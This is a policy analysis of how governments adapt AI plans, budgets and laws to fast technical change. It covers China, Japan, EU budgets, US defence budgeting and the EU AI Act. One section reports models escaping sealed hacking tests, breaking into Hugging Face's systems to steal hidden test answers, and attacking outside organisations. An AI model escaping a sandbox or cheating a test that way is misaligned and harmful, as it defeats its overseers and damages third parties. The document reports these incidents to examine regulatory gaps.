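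The politics also differ, because a higher solar target pleased manufacturers and most provincial governments, while a stricter testing duty would impose costs on a few large companies with good reasons to resist it. The speed of the Chinese revisions is therefore closer to a best case than to what drafters of AI rules should expect.

### China's 14th plan and the arrival of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 23 months into China's 14th Five-Year Plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, describes the 14th plan as treating AI mainly as a field of frontier research. The plan made AI one priority among several and included a short phrase about speeding up innovation in AI safety technology. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing for DigiChina, counted only six mentions of AI in it. The planners had assumed that their task was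 to bring about scientific breakthroughs, and had not foreseen that millions of ordinary people would be using a chatbot to write text within two years.

The Chinese government left the plan unchanged and issued separate rules. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). In July it and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The measures took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release and before the government had finished its mid-term evaluation of the plan.

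The measures apply to services that companies offer to the public in China, but not to research or internal use. Providers must use lawful sources of training data, protect users' personal information and deal with illegal content. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. The regulator could move fast because most of this framework already existed. The regulator had required algorithm filings since 2022 for systems that recommend content, and it relied on powers in earlier laws on cybersecurity and data.

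It also corrected an unworkable rule in the three months between the draft and the final text. The draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no provider of a language model could guarantee. The final version requires effective measures to make the output more accurate and reliable. However, the rules mainly concern what chatbots tell the public. They have much less to do with a model that can break into a company's network, and they do not apply at all to a developer that keeps such a model for internal use. Despite the word "interim", the text contains no expiry date.

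Economic policy took longer. In his March 2024 Government Work Report, the annual statement of priorities to the legislature, Premier Li Qiang briefly announced an "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through the rest of the economy. The State Council published the full policy in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release and four months before the plan period ended. Its targets include usage rates for AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that many of the policy's phrases reappeared nearly word for word in the next plan.

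So the new policy appeared in the yearly report and separate State Council documents until the five-year plan included it. The harm from leaving it out of the plan is hard to estimate because these other documents made up for much of the omission, but it probably included some waste. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant on Chinese technology policy who also wrote for DigiChina, describes local governments racing to build data centres in recent years, often without considering the power supply or whether anyone needed them. The 15th plan is intended to bring this construction under central coordination.

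### What the planners could still change

Set beside each other, the four cases differ most in what the planners had fixed:

| | Soviet Ryad | Fifth Generation | Solar, 2011–15 | AI, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the planners fixed | A machine design | A programming approach and special hardware | A number | A general priority for research |
| What changed | IBM's next family, then small and personal computers | Ordinary processors and workstations | Equipment prices, export markets | Generative AI reached the public |
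| First substantial response | 1976, about six years after System/370 | 1993, after the project had ended | Late 2011, within months | August 2023, after eight and a half months |
| Instrument | New models on the same design | Follow-on project | Higher target | Agency rules outside the plan |
| Main cost | A growing gap with the West | Little commercial use for ¥54 billion of work | Subsidies and wasted power | Delay, some surplus building |

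Responses were slow where engineers had built hardware, software and careers on the planners' choice. In the two fast cases, officials needed only to change a number or issue rules under powers they already had. Four cases from three countries cannot prove that this explains the difference in speed, and both fast responses happened in one country, where the cabinet can overrule most opponents. But the explanation is plausible, and it applies directly to AI. If a government wrote a particular safety test into a five-year plan, funded laboratories to run it and trained inspectors in it, replacing the test in year three would be more like leaving System/360 than raising the solar target, even if the legal amendment took a single line.

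Good information did not help much where the choice was hard to reverse. Soviet engineers followed IBM closely, and Furukawa had the figures on chip progress. Both cases support Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A government could, for example, pay laboratories for a general ability to test models rather than for one named test.

### Broad wording in the 15th plan

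China's planners seem to have drawn a similar conclusion, at least about wording. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026 and runs to 2030, has far more on AI than its predecessor. Chorzempa counted 52 mentions, while *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found 30, presumably by a stricter method. The plan includes a commitment to manage risk throughout an AI system's life, with frameworks for "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". The newsletter traces this language to President Xi Jinping's remarks to the party leadership in April 2025.

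The planners also promise to explore paths towards what English translators call either "artificial general intelligence" or "general AI". "Artificial general intelligence" usually means a system that matches people at almost any intellectual task. "General AI", the phrase used in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, could mean only AI with many uses. The Chinese term covers both meanings. In the same passage, the planners promise to build a comprehensive system for evaluating what models can do, but they do not specify which abilities it should cover.

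The newsletter calls this emphasis on general mechanisms over specific risks "a sensible approach" for a document that has to last five years. A good argument for that view is that an instruction to monitor AI and prepare for emergencies will make as much sense in 2030 as it does now, whatever models can do by then. The three specific risks the newsletter found in the plan (data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy) already look narrow in a year when AI models broke into a purpose-built secure network without help. If the planners had listed ten risks in detail, officials might have treated the list as complete.

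The objection to such wording is that it binds nobody. "Risk early warning" does not specify what a developer should test or when an agency should intervene. In DigiChina's collection, Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents, calls the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics." He was writing about its promises to companies, such as access to data from state-funded research, where the plan does not specify who decides which firms get the data. The safety passages have the same problem, so an official who did very little could still report at the end of 2030 that the country had improved its monitoring.

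The 14th plan is a test of the two views. Its phrase on AI safety technology was so general that ChatGPT didn't make it obsolete, but it also didn't help the regulator decide what to require of chatbot providers. The interim measures set those requirements, with named duties and a date. A phrase can stay current for five years because it never required anything specific, so we shouldn't praise it just for lasting.

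Even so, a vague instruction in a Chinese plan has more effect than it would in most countries' strategies. It influences the matching plans of ministries and provinces, their budgets and their officials' careers. A ministry that wants money for an emergency exercise or a testing centre can now cite the 15th plan. In its report for 2026, published alongside the plan, the planning agency went slightly further and promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. The legislature's leadership promised only more research on AI legislation, which the newsletter took as a sign that no comprehensive AI law was close.

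Broad wording therefore suits the plan if somebody writes the specific duties elsewhere and revises them more often. Chinese officials may do this through what the plan's chapter on emerging industries calls "trigger-based regulation". Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, explains the phrase in DigiChina's collection as letting a technology develop and stepping in quickly once concrete risks appear. She also warns that the resulting sudden changes of course can frighten investors. The approach suits harms that start small and become visible, such as a new kind of fraud. It would be a poor defence against a harm that is very large the first time it occurs, unless the promised monitoring catches the danger beforehand. Whether the 15th plan improves safety will depend mostly on that monitoring and on the agency that has to set it up.

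### Japan's yearly plan

Japan chose a shorter cycle for AI. Its parliament passed a law on promoting AI research and use in May 2025, and the law came fully into force that September. It created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan. The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December 2025. The law sets no interval for revising the plan, but in the plan the government commits to revising it every year for the time being because the technology changes so quickly.

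Japan was already supplementing its five-year science and technology plan with yearly strategies. The Cabinet Office's *Integrated Innovation Strategy 2025* (2025) set out that year's measures for the plan's final stage, much as China's yearly work report updates its five-year plan. For AI, the government put the main plan itself on a yearly cycle.

A recent plan can still require very little of developers. Japan's law has no fines for them. It directs companies to cooperate with government policy, and it allows the government to investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance or advice. The yearly revision mainly renews the government's own list of tasks, which makes agreement easier because legal duties don't have to change. China has almost the reverse arrangement, in which a vague plan is revised every five years and agencies issue binding rules under it.

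A later Japanese cabinet could also drop the yearly revision, without asking parliament, by adopting a plan that does not promise it. It would be most tempted to do so when updating the plan was politically awkward, which may well be when the technology had changed a great deal. A drafter who wants to borrow the Japanese model should put the maximum interval between revisions in the statute and leave the government free to revise sooner.

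## Multi-year budgets: moving money after the figures are fixed

China's planners could raise a solar target in weeks, but a government that changes course usually also has to find money, and it may have decided years earlier how to spend its budget. In the EU, spending starts with a commitment, a legal promise such as a signed contract for a supercomputer, and the payments follow over several years. Officials can seldom take back money they have committed, so after a mid-cycle shift they mostly have to work with money that is still uncommitted.

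### Four ways to move money

A government can hold back a reserve, transfer money from one part of the budget to another, change the legal purpose of a programme, or pass a supplementary budget that adds to the year's total. The EU uses all four. It adopted its 2021–27 budget in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT was released. It initially left €26 billion, or 2.4% of the total, for new needs, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU budget flexibility* (2025).

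About a fifth of this was "margins", unallocated money under the spending ceilings. The rest was in special funds above the ceilings, most of it tied to particular events such as natural disasters, mass layoffs and Brexit. No fund covered a change in technology. The closest was the Flexibility Instrument, which had €915 million a year for spending that was "unforeseen", a term the rules do not define.

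The auditors timed the quicker procedures in a sample of cases from 2021 to 2024. Changing a programme's legal purpose or the ceilings took longer:

| Route | Who must agree | Time from request or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a reserve | Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) | 2.2 months on average |
| Supplementary ("amending") budget | Parliament and the Council | 3 months on average |
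| New purpose for the supercomputing programme | The Council, after consulting Parliament | About 6 months, in 2024 and again in 2025–26 |
| New seven-year ceilings | Every member state, with Parliament's consent | More than 7 months, in 2023–24 |

Two or three months is fast even by the standards of AI. But the averages only cover the time after a department asks for money, so they exclude the time it takes to notice the need. They also exclude one case that took nearly two years while governments argued about support for Syrian refugees.

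A quick procedure is also of little use once the reserve is empty. In the first three years, the EU used 42% of its flexible money, mainly because of the war in Ukraine, disasters and inflation. About half of the flexible money it spent from 2021 to 2024 went to humanitarian emergencies and natural disasters. Only 4%, or €608 million, went to new programmes, including the Chips Act, which supports European chip production. Anyone who needs money for a new technology in year six has to compete for what is left after earlier crises.

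### The 2024 revision

In June 2023 the European Commission proposed raising the ceilings themselves. The package included the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), with €10 billion of new money for digital, clean and biological technologies. The European Parliament's *Deal on STEP* records that Parliament wanted €3 billion more. The member states agreed to €1.5 billion, all for the European Defence Fund.

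The revision totalled €64.6 billion. According to the European Parliament's *Multiannual financial framework for the years 2021 to 2027* (2024), €50 billion of that was for Ukraine, two-thirds of it as loans. STEP received 2.3% of the total. Science|Business attributed the cut to governments' unwillingness to contribute new money and a growing preference for defence spending. The unanimity rule probably made the cut worse, since any one government could block the package and most wanted a quick agreement on Ukraine.

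The same governments added €2 billion to the Flexibility Instrument, more than they gave STEP. They apparently found it easier to agree on a reserve with no fixed purpose than on a technology fund. But an AI agency would have to request a share of that reserve each time it needed money, competing with floods and refugee crises.

STEP survived mainly as a way to direct existing EU money. Projects can earn a "Sovereignty Seal" that helps them find funding, and regional funds can cover their full cost without the usual national contribution. The Brussels Times' *EU expands strategic technology funding to include defence sector* puts the EU funds involved since March 2024 at close to €24 billion, 16 times the new money. Some of the €24 billion is probably relabelled spending, because many of the projects would have qualified for EU support anyway.

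### From supercomputers to AI factories

The EU found it easier to redirect its supercomputing programme, EuroHPC. None of the six objectives in the programme's 2021 regulation allowed it to offer large-scale computing for training AI models. In September 2023 the Commission announced that it would open the machines to AI start-ups. The European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the amendment that followed, which added a seventh objective and let the programme buy computers designed for AI. The amendment took effect on 9 July 2024, ten months after the announcement and 19 months after ChatGPT's release. The new centres became known as AI factories.

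By April 2025 the Commission had decided that the AI factories were too small. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) explains that even the most advanced ones would mainly produce mid-range models. The largest has 25,000 advanced chips, and the Commission wanted "gigafactories" with more than 100,000, at an estimated €3–5 billion each. The existing law gave the programme no means of setting them up, so the EU amended the law again, with effect from 20 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026).

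Some of the second amendment was unavoidable, because gigafactories need private investors and therefore different rules on ownership and purchasing. But the Commission had to go back to the Council twice in five years because the law listed what the programme could do in too much detail. A law that gave a purpose such as "computing for AI research and testing", and left the size and type of machine to yearly work programmes, would have needed less amending.

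The legal change also came before most of the money was committed. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that the July 2026 call for up to seven sites was based on about €10 billion from public budgets and €20 billion from investors, with only about €1 billion committed. Governments could contribute their remaining pandemic recovery money only if they transferred it by 31 August, a month after the call opened. A deadline like that encourages the rushed buying that Liebman and Mahoney found in US agencies at year-end. The Council's text reduced the pressure by letting a government transfer the money before the sites were chosen and move it to another AI or quantum project if its site lost.

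### The next seven years

The Commission's proposal for 2028–34, published in July 2025, is meant to be more flexible. It would cut the number of programmes from 52 to 16 and merge farm and regional spending into one national plan per country. Agriland's *Auditors* puts the merged fund at €865 billion, out of almost €2 trillion. Governments would leave a quarter of each plan's money unassigned at the start so they could respond to crises and a mid-term review.

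In January 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, offered to let governments spend about €45 billion of the unassigned money on farmers and rural areas from the start of the budget period in 2028, without waiting for the review. Unassigned money is an obvious target in a negotiation because nobody has to give up a project to release it. If drafters want a reserve for AI testing to last, they should say in the law what it is for and who can release it.

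Brussels Signal's *EU auditors warn budget reform does not guarantee better spending* (2026) reports that the EU's auditors believe the new budget structure brings risks to financial management and needs stronger safeguards.

EU leaders failed to agree on the budget's total on 27 November 2026 after more than 12 hours of talks, and they will try again on 17 and 18 December. Xinhua's *EU leaders weigh smaller long-term budget, Ukraine funding at Brussels summit* (2026) puts the compromise from António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, at €1.58 trillion, while Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026) puts it at €1.78 trillion. These are probably the same offer in 2025 prices and in current prices, because the Commission proposed €1.76 trillion in 2025 prices, or €1.98 trillion in current prices. If so, Costa was offering to cut the Commission's figure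 by about a tenth. Germany still considers his offer too expensive, while Spain and Italy want more for farming and the regions.

If there is still no deal when the current budget ends, the EU treaties extend the 2027 spending ceilings into the following year. This keeps the EU solvent but preserves a division of money from 2020. Many spending programmes also expire at the end of 2027, even if their replacements are not ready.

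### The Pentagon's two-year wait

The US defence department's budgets cover shorter periods, but new ones take longer to arrive. Its process of planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE) dates from 1961 and takes roughly two years from first draft to funding. The armed services spend a year or more working out what they need, the president sends Congress a combined request early in the following year, and the money is due on 1 October.

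Suppose an officer read in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network, and wanted a new programme to defend military networks against such models. The budget request for the 2027 financial year was already complete, so the programme would have to go into the 2028 request and would get money in October 2027 at the earliest. If the UK AI Security Institute's February estimate of the doubling time held, models could by then complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long as in April 2026.

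Congress also rarely finishes on time. When it misses the October deadline, it normally passes a stopgap law, called a continuing resolution, that keeps spending at the previous year's level. A typical stopgap bars the Pentagon from starting new programmes or increasing production of existing ones. Work on last year's priorities therefore continues, while anything that responds to a recent change has to wait. In 2025 Congress passed no regular defence budget and put the Pentagon on a stopgap for the whole year, though it allowed some new programmes to start.

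The Pentagon can move money faster by shifting limited sums within an account on its own authority, or larger sums if the congressional defence committees approve. It used such shifts to fund part of Replicator, a drive begun in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. These shifts require an existing budget line with money to spare and usually a senior official to push them through, so they suit one urgent project better than a steady stream of small changes.

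The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which Congress set up to examine the process, made 28 recommendations. It wanted to replace PPBE with a new system that groups money by military capability, so that managers could more easily move it between research, purchasing and maintenance. It also proposed letting some operating money carry over into a second year, raising the limits on transfers, and allowing certain new programs to start under stopgap funding.

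The Pentagon began with 13 steps from the commission's interim report that the commission thought possible immediately or in the near term, which are covered in the *DoD Implementation Plan for PPBE Interim Rpt 2023* (2024). That work was under way in March 2024, according to a news release from Joint Base San Antonio. There is little public evidence of progress since then, and none that Congress had adopted the new budget structure by late 2026. Robert Hale, the commission's co-chair, told reporters that full adoption could take up to five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Counting from the commission's creation, the reform would then take about as long as an EU budget lasts.

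Pentagon leaders wanted something simpler from Congress. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defence, called a return to "predictable and routine resourcing" the most important reform. She had a point. A budget that arrived on time every October would help new programmes more than most of the commission's proposals, though it would still take two years to prepare.

### Edinburgh's supercomputer

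Shorter commitments let a government correct itself sooner, but they also let it cancel projects that others have started to rely on. In October 2023 the UK government announced that the University of Edinburgh would host an £800 million supercomputer, due to start work in 2025. The university had spent £31 million on a new wing for it by the time a newly elected Labour government withdrew the funding on 2 August 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*. Ministers also dropped £500 million for other AI computing that day.

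The two parties still disagree about whether the money existed. The government blamed "unfunded commitments", according to Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025). The Stack's *Labour does a Scottish supercomputer U-turn* quotes a Conservative spokesman who said his party had fully funded it. Both may be partly right, because the spending settlement then in force ended in March 2025, and much of the bill for a machine due that year would have fallen in a period with no budget.

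In June 2025 the same Labour government restored up to £750 million. The reversal had delayed the project by ten months, during which the largest AI training runs grew almost fourfold at the rate Epoch AI estimates. It also gave universities a reason to be careful about building another hall before funding is secure. The project was unprotected between one government's announcement and another's multi-year settlement. This matters to a safety agency too, because it needs computers and long contracts with specialists.

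### Who updates the rules

AI safety bodies cost very little beside supercomputers and fighter jets. The three best-known government ones have quite different terms of funding:

| | EU AI Office, safety unit | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 36 to just over 40 in mid-2026 | More than 150 in early 2025 | No reliable public figure |
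| Money | Part of the Commission's budget | About £66 million a year | $10 million at first |
| Source | EU seven-year and annual budgets | Science ministry's multi-year settlement | Yearly vote in Congress |
| Settled until | End of 2027 | March 2029 | End of each financial year |

The European figures come from two counts. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the lower number a few days before the office gained powers to demand access to models and fine their developers. The UK figure is older and comes from an opinion article by Voss, a member of the European Parliament who was arguing for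 a bigger AI Office. The American figure is the initial budget of the centre's predecessor and comes from a weak source, Longterm Wiki's *EU AI Office*.

The EU unit supervises companies under a binding law, while the British institute mostly researches and tests. Even so, it is odd that the body with the strongest legal powers seems to have far fewer specialists than the one that relies on developers' cooperation.

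The main difficulty in adding staff is that a permanent post is a commitment for decades and comes out of the EU's administrative spending. The auditors note that this part of the budget already needs €1.6 billion of special funds for 2026 and 2027. The seven-year budget matters less. Voss counted about 85 people in the whole AI Office in early 2025, so its staff grew by around two-thirds in a year and a half under ceilings fixed in 2020. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, doubling a unit of 40 would cost €6 million a year, less than half of 1% of what the Flexibility Instrument now has annually.

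Recruitment is the other limit. A government can approve a post in three months and then spend a year looking for someone who can test a frontier model and will accept a public salary. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office had more than 125 staff in 2025 and planned to add 35 by the end of that year. That would have made about 160, but Virkkunen's figure in 2026 was still only "more than 140". MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports plans for a further 53.

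A small, fixed staff can keep a rule current if the rule doesn't give them too much work. Forty people can revise a list of required tests every year if developers must run the tests and hand over the results. They could not keep up if the law required them to test every covered model themselves, since more than a hundred models may exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028. Designing new tests also takes staff time, as the British institute found with Zero Energy.

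Drafters should therefore estimate how much work a provision will create each year, along with how often it will need review. They can also let the agency hire outside experts by contract, as the AI Act does for evaluations, so that it can handle a surge of new models without waiting for new staff positions. Contractors bring conflicts of interest, though, because the people who can test frontier models often work for the companies that make them.

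Fees would let the budget grow with the industry. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission charges the largest platforms the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide yearly net income. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no such fee for model developers. An agency funded by fees from three or four companies may become reluctant to offend them, so the law should fix the formula and give the companies no say in the total. The law also has to specify how the formula can change. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in those decisions rather than in a delegated act, which the law required.

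## Legislative cycles: when the technology changes before or after the vote

Even a well-staffed, well-funded agency can enforce only the law it has, which legislators may have written for older technology. If the technology changes before the vote, legislators can rewrite the bill and accept a delay. If it changes afterwards, they have to pass another bill. The EU did both with its AI Act, rewriting it during negotiations in 2023 and amending it in 2026. In many countries, unfinished bills lapse when a parliamentary session or term ends, as Canada's AI bill did.

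### Rewriting the AI Act after ChatGPT

On 21 April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which regulated AI by its use. It would ban a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, and regulate "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit or marking exams. Anyone selling a system for a high-risk use would have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and make sure a person could oversee it. Most other AI would face no new duties. This approach works well for a product with one purpose, since the maker of a program that ranks CVs knows employers will use it for hiring.

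The model behind ChatGPT could rank CVs, mark essays or write computer code, and its developer could not know which a customer would choose. The member states had been discussing such general-purpose AI since late 2021, but the position they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, would have left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk duties applied to it. In June 2023, the European Parliament went further and voted for duties on the developers of the models themselves. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after three days of talks.

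The final text requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document certain information about it, though the European Commission notes an exemption for open-source models. Providers need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training content (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Developers of models above the compute threshold must also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

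The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties on models began to apply a year later, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. But the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. That was 44 months after ChatGPT's release, compared with eight and a half months for China's narrower rules on chatbots.

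Rewriting the bill was probably still the EU's quickest option. If legislators had passed the 2021 design and dealt with general-purpose models later, they would have needed a new proposal from the Commission, and the Act's first amendment did not come until July 2026. But they added the chapter on models while leaving the part on high-risk systems largely unchanged, and that part soon ran into problems.

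### Why the high-risk duties moved

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as CV-ranking software, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

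Legislators explain the delay in the recitals, the numbered statements of reasons that open an EU law. The technical standards were late. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. Without one, it has to interpret terms such as "sufficient accuracy" itself, and can't be sure the regulator will agree. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that supervise companies and the system for checking products before sale. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs by more than they could justify.

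Neither reason concerns a change in AI. The legislators were correcting their own timetable, which had given standards bodies and governments too little time.

EU lawmakers nearly ran out of time to postpone the deadline. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, but talks collapsed the following spring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes a dispute over machinery and medical devices. The centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted these products to follow their own sector's laws instead of the AI Act. Several governments and the centre-left refused, and the negotiators left without setting a date to resume.

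If the two sides had not agreed, the duties would have started in August without the standards. Few people wanted that, which helps explain why they had a deal by early May. The deal moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope. Medical devices stayed in scope, but the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where an existing sector law gives equal protection, so that companies don't have to meet the same requirement twice.

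Parliament voted on the regulation postponing the high-risk duties on 16 June, and the Council voted on 29 June. The European Union's Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, six days before the first of those duties would have started. EU laws enter into force 20 days after publication unless they set another date. Under that rule, the regulation would have entered into force on 13 August, after the duties had begun, so the legislators included an urgent start.

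### Adding a ban on intimate images

The regulation also adds a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Around the turn of the year, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had used it to undress large numbers of people in photographs. The recitals don't name Grok, but they cite the spread of "nudification" apps and "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption.

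Such apps had existed since at least 2019, so legislators could have banned them in the original Act. By 2026 the difference was mostly scale, because a popular chatbot would do the same thing for anyone who asked.

The legislators limited the ban to two kinds of system. A blanket ban would have covered almost every image generator, since determined users can get such images out of most of them. Providers may not sell systems intended to produce these images, or systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produce them. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Drafters of safety rules could borrow this wording, because the required level of protection rises as filters improve, without an amendment to the law. Providers would lose some legal certainty,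 however, because they cannot be sure beforehand that a regulator will find their filters good enough.

The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the Grok affair. This is fast for EU law and depended on luck. A bill to amend the Act was already before Parliament, so supporters could add the ban to it without waiting for a new proposal.

### Necessary repair or borrowed time

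In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna says the regulation increases legal certainty and proves that Europe can act with "unity, ambition and speed". On this view, the legislators found a fault in their timetable and fixed it before it caused harm.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and a later start date does not ease them.

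The case for repair is strong but limited. A duty that companies cannot interpret, supervised by authorities that don't exist, protects few people and costs small firms the most. Besides changing dates, the regulation exempted machinery and replaced a duty to make sure that staff understand AI with a weaker one to take measures to support their learning. Raposo's word "cosmetic" therefore seems too harsh, at least for makers of machinery.

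But the postponement did not speed up the standards. The Commission had proposed starting the duties a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators made those dates fixed instead, which gives companies more certainty. If the standards slip again, the EU will need another amendment. The recitals address this only by telling the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in due time.

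The delay will also last longer than 16 months for some products. A system whose type and model was on the market before the duties start can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. The delay extends this exemption to every system first sold between August 2026 and December 2027. Developers who update their products often will lose it quickly, but a supplier of hiring software that rarely changes could keep it for years.

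### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it believed was sealed off. Two models, including its flagship Sol, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, according to The Next Web. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented" and said the models were trying to cheat by stealing the test's hidden answers.

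Other companies had similar accidents. Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

It is unclear how much of this the AI Act covers, because the Act is written as a law about products. Most of its duties attach to a model that a company places on the market or a system that it puts into service. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point, and separately exempts AI built solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release, according to Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, an unofficial copy of the text. The July amendment changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but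 not these exemptions. They rest on the assumption that danger begins when customers get the product, which made sense in 2021, when a model under test could do little harm outside the laboratory.

The Commission denies there is a gap. It told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiators on the Act, also thinks the powers are sufficient, but that the AI Office needs political backing and resources to use them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, sees no consensus on how these powers apply to a model that has not been released.

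Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, an analysis for the testing organisation Apollo Research, suggests reconciling the provisions by distinguishing testing a model from "internal deployment", in which a company's own staff use an unreleased model. Pistillo concludes that internal deployment arguably falls under the Act unless the system serves only scientific research, but that testing before internal deployment arguably falls outside it. If the Act does cover a model, however, its developer must address the largest risks during development too. On this reading, two companies could have the same accident in the same kind of test but have different obligations to the regulator, depending on what each had done or planned to do with its model.

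In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in but may not require developers to report future ones. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the break-in. It had not reported an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Commission has acknowledged that the Act required OpenAI to report the May incident.

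The Commission now has a chance to settle the question. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls the resulting inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic the first real test of enforcement. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It could open formal proceedings in December or January, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but several legal experts doubt this theory. If a company contests a fine, the EU's courts will probably take years to decide.

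A drafter can avoid the dispute by attaching the duty to an activity instead of a release. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. A testing law could go further and cover anyone who runs a frontier model with tools that can reach outside networks. The research exemption also protects universities and small firms from heavy paperwork, but a duty limited to frontier models would not apply to most of them.

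### Canada's bill and the end of a session

The EU at least had time to finish its AI law. After a European election, a new Parliament can resume work on an unfinished Commission proposal. Canada's AI bill had no such protection and lapsed before it could pass.

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. The Act would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left the definition to later regulations, which officials expected to take about two years after the bill passed. ChatGPT came out five and a half months after the bill was introduced. A year later the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee studying the bill a set of amendments that listed the high-impact uses and added duties for general-purpose systems.

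The committee had not finished its work when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who was resigning, had asked for a prorogation so that his party could choose a new leader, a reason unrelated to AI. Prorogation closes a session and ends every government bill that has not passed, so almost 31 months of work on the bill stopped. Members of the House of Commons can vote to revive such a bill at the stage it had reached, but only within the same Parliament, and an election followed in April.

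Some of that loss may have been worthwhile, because a lapsed bill lets a new government start from current evidence. This one was designed in 2022 and added to later. If it had passed at the end of 2024 and the regulations had taken two years, its main duties would have started around now, with definitions drafted for the models of 2023. Still, legislators can update an old bill without abandoning it, as the EU did, and a country that starts again has no AI-specific duties in force in the meantime.

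### The last weeks of a Congress

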